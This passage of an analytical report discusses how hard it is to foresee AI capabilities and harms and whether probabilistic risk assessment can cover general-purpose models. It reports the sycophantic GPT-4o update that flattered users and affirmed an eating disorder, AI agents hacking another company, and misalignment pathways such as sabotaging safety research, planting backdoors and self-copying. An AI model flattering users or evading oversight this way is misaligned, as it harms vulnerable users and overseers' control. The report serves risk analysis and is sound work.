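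Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples weren't necessary. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer. Most of their tests were on a later version of GPT-3 that was already available through OpenAI's public interface. They also tried two ways of asking for the final answer, A and B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

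| Test | Direct, A | Step by step, A | Direct, B | Step by step, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic with several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Coin Flip (keeping track of a coin) | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning from general knowledge) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |

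The arithmetic gains are large with either wording. The apparent gain on StrategyQA disappears with wording B, so it probably had little to do with reasoning.

A tester using ordinary few-shot prompts would have missed most of the model's arithmetic ability. The model scored 33.8 percent on MultiArith when the prompt included eight examples that gave only the answers, and 93 percent when the examples also showed the working.

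Kojima and colleagues didn't change the model, so the ability must already have been there. Cases that involve fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) are harder to classify. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes calling fine-tuning elicitation if it makes a behavior within the model's reach more reliable, and creation if it extends that reach. Safety testers could in principle have found an elicited ability before release, but not one that somebody created afterward.

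### Gains without retraining

By 2023, researchers had found many ways to improve a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared them by estimating the compute-equivalent gain of each:

gain = training compute an unimproved model would need to match the result ÷ training compute of the improved model

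Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and math, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have, and it took only about 0.1 percent as much computing power as the original training.

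Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5. Some were expensive to use. For example, having a second model choose the best of 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a math test but made each answer cost about 200 times as much.

Davidson and colleagues based these figures on other people's experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test does not make a model better at everything. OpenAI itself made some of the improvements, such as a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, so those were not surprises from outside the company.

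Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, which means introducing protections before a model reaches the level that seems dangerous. If a developer expects models to become dangerous at a certain amount of training compute and later improvements to have a gain of 5, the protections should start at a fifth of that amount. But the right buffer may vary greatly between abilities. Fine-tuning a model on human examples and preferences gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests.

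### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies show that the effect persists, but its size depends heavily on the comparison. Several examine scaffolds, programs that give a model tools and organize its work into steps.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the best models in a simple scaffold with the best scaffolds outsiders had built, on a set of software engineering tasks. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised average success by almost 40 percent. It later narrowed, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy.

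Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. The paper's summary reports the 28-point figure, but the simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so how the scaffolds organized the work may not explain the whole gap.

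More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave models machine learning problems from past competitions. Letting a model read files and run its own code made by far the largest difference. With the strongest models, nothing they added to a simple coding agent significantly improved results. On one set of 14 problems, a single agent did well enough to win a medal 56 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for three agents that could message each other.

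Step-by-step prompting now improves scores less, because models often reason in writing without being told to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition math with its reasoning mode switched off. Step-by-step prompting raised its score by only 2.7 points over asking for just the answer, but the model wrote at length on 79 percent of the questions even when asked for just the answer. When the researchers prevented this by starting the answer themselves and cutting the model off after a few words, the gain from step-by-step prompting was 16 points.

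A tester who gives a current model ordinary tools and lets it reason will therefore avoid much of the error that people made in 2022. These studies compare only existing techniques, so they can't show how much a future technique would add.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder received affirmations that celebrated hunger.

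Users complained, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before release in unusual detail. The company had checked the model's math, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Staff had talked to the model at length, and a few users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. The test results were good and the users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

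Sycophancy in GPT-4o was what PRA analysts call a known omission. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. But it had no test for sycophancy in its release process and had not told its testers to look for it.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

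A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured whether users liked the answers, so more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let concerns about model behavior block a release even when the metrics were good.

### Emotional reliance and the state lawsuits

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus for the company. According to the UK AI Security Institute, more than one in three people in the UK have used AI for social contact or emotional support.

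OpenAI had discussed the risk of emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. Some early testers had used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, and the company said the matter needed more study. But by April 2025, OpenAI had not made its research on emotional reliance part of its release process.

This kind of harm can look minor in a test and still affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people, too few to notice without looking for them, while 800 million weekly users would include about 1.2 million.

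On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

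The states say these harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. All the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has said that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

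These are allegations, and the states have a reason to call the harms foreseeable, since they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about known risks. But OpenAI's own documents show that it knew about sycophancy and emotional reliance before the April 2025 update. State attorneys general had also already written to other developers, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. This evidence doesn't show that anyone could have predicted what would happen to a particular user.

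The October suits also mention AI agents that hacked into other companies. The best-known case is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes it to experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The attack was therefore not a discovery made after release, and it shows that harm can begin before a developer has finished testing for it.

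### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Some hobbyists reconstruct the source code of old video games from the finished programs to run the games on new machines, modify them or preserve code that might be lost. In the most demanding form, matching decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same program as the original. This used to take a group of volunteers years for a moderately large game.

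By October 2026, hobbyists had found that AI models could do much of the work of reverse engineering video games. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced its closure on October 15. Its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, wrote that recent models such as GPT-6-Astra could greatly speed up the work if people guided them and reviewed the code. But some people were using AI to finish volunteers' projects without contributing to them, and others were rushing out barely functional versions of the games. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* reports that the site later disabled its public index but planned to keep records of existing projects.

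No developer seems to have published a test of this use before release. The underlying ability was less surprising, because reverse engineering is a standard part of the security contests that testers adapt for AI models. Someone who knew the results of those tests could have predicted that models would help with decompilation, but to predict that they would break up a community of volunteers, that person would also have needed to know that the community existed and depended on the work being slow.

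### Unforeseen or underrated

The cases sort roughly as follows:

| Case | What people already knew | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Examples in a prompt can improve answers | One short sentence could quadruple a math score |
| Tools and scaffolds | Models do better with tools | How large and cheap the gains would be |
| GPT-4o update | Models can be sycophantic | This update had the problem, and users' ratings would hide it |
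| Emotional reliance | Some users form bonds with a chatbot | How many people would seek personal advice |
| Game decompilation | Models can do some reverse engineering | Who would use the ability, and what it would do to them |

Step-by-step prompting comes closest to an unknown omission. OpenAI underrated the risks of sycophancy and emotional reliance, but both were already on the list of possible harms, so a longer list would not have helped. Like the overlooked mechanisms in nuclear plants, the game projects followed an unfamiliar path within a familiar general class.

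Five cases can't show how common each kind of surprise is. People write about surprises that turn out to be important, and seldom about a model that behaved as its developer expected.

### What trends and tests predicted

Developers can predict some abilities well. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it used much smaller models to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Both forecasts were accurate, although OpenAI warned that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

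Trends can also give the right direction but the wrong speed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew to 2.8 times as long each year. In February 2026, it changed the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times as long each year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. People following the trend would have expected models to improve at hacking, but they could have prepared too late.

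Researchers disagree about whether some abilities appear too suddenly for any trend to predict. In 2022, a group led by Jason Wei called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed dozens of examples, such as arithmetic, in which, as models grew, performance stayed near chance and then rose sharply.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten parts and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each part right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰:

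| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden jumps in GPT-3's performance largely disappeared.

Forecasters can anticipate a jump in a model's performance on a task by tracking its performance on the parts. The risk can still rise suddenly, because some harms require every step to succeed. A model that gets 70 percent of the steps right may be nearly harmless at such a task, while one that gets 99 percent right may be dangerous. Testers also can't measure the parts of a task that nobody has thought of.

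Step-by-step prompting was thought to work only in large models. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series of models, each from one developer and in several sizes. On competition math, larger models gained more in seven of the eight series when step-by-step prompting was compared with simply asking for the answer, but in only four when it was compared with forcing a short answer. On a set of logic and language tasks, larger models gained more in six series under the first comparison and in all eight under the second. The choice of comparison can therefore create or hide an apparent effect of size.

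### Better elicitation before release

Testers can find more abilities before release by trying harder to elicit them. Starace notes that METR, an independent evaluator, spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR spent less time on the others and treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on a software engineering test with little elicitation effort and 62.2 percent with more.

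Some developers now plan for improvements that outsiders make to their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to test models with the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use. The reviewers praised the company for considering that AI-run research could produce unexpected improvements, but gave it only 25 percent for explaining how it allows for later improvements. They wanted more detail on reasoning models, whose users can often get better results by paying for more computation. The commitment covers only tools in the "current ecosystem", so a developer could fulfill it and still miss a technique invented after release.

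## Whether open-ended AI systems defeat scenario enumeration

Developers miss some uses and abilities of a model even when they test it carefully before release. Several researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody can list the scenarios for a general-purpose AI system well enough to calculate its risk. Their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. A PRA needs a bounded system whose functions somebody has specified.
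2. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, users or surroundings.
3. Its internal mechanisms are not designed parts with known ways of failing.
4. Models and their surroundings change faster than people gain experience with them.
5. People and AI agents adapt to safeguards.
6. The modeled scenarios may therefore carry only a minority of the risk.

The first five points are about how many scenarios a list omits, but the conclusion is about risk coverage, C, so the argument also needs evidence about where the harm is concentrated.

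### What it means for missing scenarios to dominate

Missing scenarios dominate an estimate if either of these conditions holds:

- The unmodeled risk is greater than the modeled risk, so C is below 0.5.
- Doubt about C widens the range of the total more than doubt about the model's parameters does.

Since the total risk is the modeled risk divided by C, analysts can check the second condition by comparing ratios. The fictional reactor in the first example had a reported band from 15 to 40 accidents per million reactor-years, a factor of 2.7. If C could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.96, the total could vary by a further factor of 4.8, so doubt about C dominates the uncertainty in the total.

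An estimate can meet one condition without the other. If analysts somehow knew that C was exactly 0.2, they could multiply the modeled risk by 5 without adding any uncertainty. Neither condition is unique to AI. At the reference plant in the NRC's Level 3 project, a PRA that left out fires, earthquakes, high winds and shutdown would have had a C of at most about 0.4.

The second condition is harder to meet for AI than it looks, because the parameters are so uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success. It succeeds once in 10,000 attempts if the steps are independent, but once in 10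 if a single ability decides all four. The estimate for a scenario already on the list can therefore vary a thousandfold. Doubt about C would add more uncertainty than that only if C could range from nearly 1 to below 0.001.

### Endless scenarios and specified functions

Jackson and colleagues argue that PRA works in nuclear power and spaceflight because engineers there can specify and bound the ways a system can fail. They don't think engineers can do this for the most advanced AI systems.

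Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, explains why specified functions matter. He tells analysts to start by clearly describing the "success scenario", in which everything goes as planned, and to treat every accident as a departure from it. According to *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012), analysts can then get a complete set of risk scenarios by listing every action and result that success requires and considering how each could fail.

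For a reactor, success means shutting down on demand, keeping the core cooled and holding in radioactive material. The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose model is something like "do what users want without causing harm". Failing to do that covers every possible failure scenario, but it gives an analyst no specific events to put in an event tree.

A system can also cause harm when it works correctly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended. A model that writes working software for a thief has performed its function, so an analyst who looks only for failed functions will miss this kind of harm.

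Defenders of PRA can answer that reactors have endless scenarios too. A pipe can break at any point and by any amount, so analysts group breaks that call for the same safeguards. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, accept that the number of possible futures is infinite, but consider a set of scenarios comprehensive once the remaining uncertainty is small enough for analysts to say conclusively whether the system is safe.

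Grouping scenarios can make an infinite list manageable. It works for pipe breaks because the same pumps and water supplies respond to every break in the group, so one calculation can represent them all. "Fraud" isn't a group of that kind, since a fake invoice and a cloned voice have to get past different safeguards. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) also points out that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem.

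### No fixed list of uses

Khlaaf argues that general models have no defined operating limits, and that the number of applications has made their risk "intractable" to evaluate. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly argues that engineers can hardly foresee all the relevant conditions for an autonomous machine if nobody knows or restricts where it will operate.

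Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast advanced AI with new medicines. A regulator may not know whether a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, so the main question is how likely it is. For advanced AI, they argue, analysts can't list all the events that need a probability.

Khlaaf's own remedy is the best reply to this premise. She wants each intended use assessed separately, based on an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where approval for highways in clear weather doesn't extend to city streets. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

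Suppose a hospital uses a model only to draft discharge letters, gives it no tools or internet access, and has a doctor check every draft. An analyst can list most of the errors a letter could contain. It could give the wrong patient, diagnosis, drug, dose, or follow-up appointment, or include someone else's details. The model may get a dose wrong for a reason nobody has thought of, but "wrong dose" is already on the list. C could be high here, even though the same model can do thousands of other things.

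*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. It suggests that a simpler system that engineers can analyze may be the more logical choice for many safety-critical jobs.

The remedy helps the hospital much more than it helps the model's developer, because assessing more intended uses would still leave out criminal ones. The hospital's assessment also holds only while the hospital enforces the limits. If staff start asking the letter-writing tool for treatment advice, they are using it in a way the analyst didn't consider.

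### Mechanisms that nobody designed

Touzet and colleagues describe AI models as "grown" from data and computing power, so their developers have no blueprint of the internal logic. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast this with a power grid, where analysts can divide the system into generators, transformers and breakers and then combine the failure rates of the parts. Khlaaf objects to borrowing fault trees from hardware engineering, which rest on the assumption that breakdowns are random. She writes that a machine-learning model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns.

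However, PRA analysts already model human operators, whom nobody designed. They have no blueprint of an operator's brain, but they can use records and simulator exercises to estimate how often operators skip a step. They could treat an AI model the way they often treat reactor software, using one event to represent a wrong output from any internal cause.

That works if the possible outputs are few, as they are for the discharge letters, but not if the model can take a kind of action that is missing from the event tree. As with reactor software, several copies of a model shouldn't count as separate safeguards. When the outputs are limited, not knowing how a model works mostly adds doubt about the probabilities of listed scenarios and gives little support to the claim that most of the risk is unlisted.

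### Too little time to learn

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, the way an insurer checks a flood model against flood records, because no such catastrophe has happened. They add that near misses are poorly documented. Most risk models also describe a situation at a single point in time, while the situation keeps changing. Wisakanto and colleagues note that fine-tuning, a new release or the AI itself can change how a system makes decisions. They compare the analyst's task to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

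If a developer replaces its model every six months and one version causes no catastrophe in that time, we can be 95 percent confident only that its catastrophe rate was below about 6 per year (3 ÷ 0.5). Carpenter and colleagues also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

For frequent harms, though, experience builds up far faster with AI than with reactors. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a model and one in a million goes wrong in a particular way, there are 100 cases a day to learn from. Successive models from one developer probably share many faults, so evidence about older models is still somewhat useful. The premise is weak for most of the harms people report every day, though it is convincing for rare catastrophes and for harms that take years to appear.

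### Attackers who change their route

Unlike a flood, an attacker searches for the weak point in a defense. Jackson and colleagues write that an attack may last for weeks, with attackers and defenders reacting to each other, while most risk models assume one likely route and one fixed defense. Wisakanto and colleagues think an AI system might discover failure modes that nobody knew about. Nuclear PRA offers little guidance on either problem, since even the NRC's Level 3 project left out sabotage.

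Adaptation can lower C even when the safeguards work. Suppose attackers cause $80 million of harm a year through routes listed in the model and $20 million through unlisted routes, so C is 0.8. The developer blocks 90 percent of the harm through the listed routes, and a quarter of the blocked harm moves to the unlisted ones. The listed routes now cause $8 million and the unlisted ones $38 million. Total harm has fallen by more than half, but C has dropped to 0.17.

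That result depends on attackers having alternatives. If every route to a harm passes through the same few steps, attackers must still complete those steps, however often they change tactics.

### Severe outcomes and shared bottlenecks

Kaplan describes finding scenarios mainly by working forward from initiating events or back from end states. He also mentions starting from "middle states" and tracing their causes and effects. Starting from an end state or a middle state suits an open-ended system, because analysts can sometimes set a limit on the harm without knowing what caused it.

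AI harms have no common physical source like a reactor's melted fuel. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analyst can use that threshold to decide which outcomes matter, but still has to find the ways an AI system could cause them.

Some outcomes have physical requirements. Anyone planning a biological attack has to obtain and release an organism, however much advice an AI model gives. An upper limit on how often people could do both would apply to every such plan, including plans no analyst has imagined.

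A bottleneck can also limit smaller harms, as a fictional payment agent shows. The agent pays a company's suppliers, and the bank accepts at most 500 payments a year from it, none above $50,000. The agent might misread an invoice, follow instructions hidden in an email or pursue some goal of its own. Whatever the cause, its payments can't exceed 500 × $50,000, or $25 million a year. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining hard guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks, a combination they found in all five industries they compared. But the bank's limit covers only payments. If the agent can also read customer records, the company needs another limit for leaks, and if the agent can change the bank's settings, the $25 million limit no longer holds.

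Analysts who use these methods need a complete list of severe outcomes instead of a complete list of causes. The list of outcomes is much shorter, but somebody still has to look for what is missing from it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no developer had committed to a process for identifying new domains of risk, and it scored every developer between 0 and 10 percent on that criterion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks test for risks that people already recognize and understand, and only 2 test for entirely unforeseen behavior.

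The 2 is unsurprising because it is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of. Together, the findings suggest that developers and testers do little organized searching beyond familiar outcomes, though neither shows how much risk is missing.

### Using AI to search

More capable AI could do some of the searching for unmodeled scenarios. Kaplan recommends a technique from Russian engineering in which analysts ask, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" This makes finding scenarios a problem of invention, which suits a model that can propose and criticize many ideas quickly.

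*The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a study by Diemert and Weber in which 64 percent of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. Current models would probably do better. The paper's main concern is what it calls the "competence shadow," the effect of AI output on human thinking. An analyst who starts from a long, polished list may find it harder to notice what the list leaves out.

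Carpenter and colleagues propose a more organized search. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, insurance underwriters separately estimate its probability and cost, and the process repeats. American insurers have already done something similar for terrorism, when a government program asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta.

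They divide the total risk into three parts:

total risk = observed + imagined + unimagined

Each new story moves an event from the unimagined part to the imagined part. Suppose that an event happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, and that an analyst would have noticed it anyway with probability π. Without the exercise, the analyst's estimate is too low by an average of:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

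If the event happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion, and the analyst had a 30 percent chance of noticing it, the shortfall is 0.7 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $140 million a year.

This formula gives the value of the stories people have written, but not the size of the risk that remains. Carpenter and colleagues leave the unimagined part out of the comparison because neither kind of analyst can detect it. They also warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about what is left.

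More capable AI might create new scenarios faster than it helps people find old ones, so C could rise or fall. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI models to estimate AI risk, particularly if the models become aware that someone is evaluating them.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Suppose that analysts have done all this and calculate a very low risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

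P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in a million, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it does:

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The result is about 1 in 100,000, or 11 times the calculated risk, and roughly nine tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Keeping the last two numbers fixed and changing the calculated risk gives:

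| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 100,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |

A better calculation can't bring the result below 1 in 100,000 unless it also makes a flaw less likely or less dangerous.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals' papers do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a flaw. A 1999 safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000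 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit there is very little basis for choosing a value. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. Earlier analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit.

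Other flaws have been serious. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the bomb's designers left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, about a quarter to a half of the actual 15.

The formula doesn't give C, because a missing scenario is only one kind of flaw. Ord and colleagues also count arithmetic mistakes and wrong theories as flaws. Some flaws make an estimate too high. If analysts calculate a 10 percent risk, and there is an even chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is really 1 percent, the combined estimate is 5.5 percent.

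A second, independent argument can help a great deal. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, which would bring the total in the example back to about 1 in a million. But two AI safety arguments aren't independent if both assume that testers have found everything a model can do.

### Which AI estimates missing scenarios dominate

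Whether C is below 0.5 depends on the estimate:

| Estimate | Is C below 0.5? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All harm from a general-purpose model, based on a few scenarios | Likely | The list leaves out whole categories of known harm |
| A risk of catastrophe around 1 in a million or lower for an advanced general-purpose model | Likely | Even a small chance of an important omission outweighs the calculated risk |
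| A risk of catastrophe of several percent or more | Unproven | The missing scenarios would have to add several more percentage points |
| Damage from one well-defined kind of attack | Unproven | Many variants may share the same few steps |
| Harm from a narrow deployment with enforced limits | Unproven, and often unlikely | Analysts can list most of the harmful outputs |

Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on total risk. That is plausible for an estimate of all harm from a model, if the figures for the listed scenarios aren't too high.

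When a risk estimate is very low, even unlikely omissions can matter. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that analysts have overlooked something important, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if they have, the omission adds about 1 in a million to the risk, which is enough to double a calculated risk of 1 in a million. Few people could confidently rule out an omission of that size for a new general-purpose model.

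A high estimate limits how low C can be, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. If the listed scenarios give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, C is below 0.5 only if the true chance is above 20 percent. If they give more than 50 percent, C can't be below 0.5. Showing that a list is incomplete doesn't show that the true chance is twice the estimate.

Uncertainty about C is also unlikely to be the main source of uncertainty in many of these estimates, because the parameters for even a single kind of attack may be uncertain by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Uncertainty about C is more likely to be the main source for a narrow, heavily used deployment where people have counted the known errors well, even if C is fairly high.

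Missing scenarios can account for most of the total risk without changing a decision based on that total. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard as most helpful. An omitted scenario would change that ranking only if one safeguard worked much better against it than the others did.

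## Stating an AI risk estimate that may be missing scenarios

Readers can judge whether missing scenarios outweigh the modeled ones in an AI risk estimate only if the developer explains what the estimate covers. Many published estimates don't do this. Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts largely measure what a model can do, such as how well it hacks. A test score is only an input to a risk model. It includes no scenarios, so readers can't assess what share of the risk has been modeled.

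The PRA framework of Wisakanto and colleagues and Anthropic's risk reports on its own models both go further and also make some allowance for what they leave out.

### A buffer with no stated size

Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks by whether anyone is aware of them and whether anyone understands them. For risks that are neither recognized nor understood, they recommend repeated assessment and an "ample buffer" in the result, but they don't say there how large it should be. The report card at the end of an assessment adds up the scenarios the assessors examined.

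Other parts of the framework help readers judge the total. Each result carries a code for the depth of the assessment, which shows whether assessors looked only at broad groups of aspects or also at individual aspects and their side effects. Assessors also log their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

Assessors choose from bands of likelihood instead of giving exact probabilities, partly to avoid false precision. A wide band can hide the fact that scenarios are missing. For example, if a band ran from 1 to 10 percent, a team with a modeled risk of 1.5 percent could have missed four fifths of the total risk, and the true figure of 7.5 percent would still be in the same band. If the modeled risk were 3 percent, missing the same share would put the true figure at 15 percent, in the next band up.

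### Anthropic's line for other pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of July 15. One section deals with misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, backdoors planted in code to help future models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the expected harm into three parts:

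total = eight listed pathways + other pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

The middle term is Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Few published AI risk estimates have one, and Anthropic deserves credit for including it. The company rates this term as low in a section of about two pages headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The argument rests largely on the company's own effort to think of pathways, which is weak evidence because even professional mechanics overlooked missing branches in a fault tree. A second list of pathways, compiled independently, would be stronger evidence.

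Nobody can calculate C from the ratings because they are words, but the ratings can still change. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also raised a past rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Late discoveries like this one also raised the NRC's estimates for past years.

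### What outside reviewers found missing

METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. Its reviews of the sections on automated research and development are the most informative about omissions.

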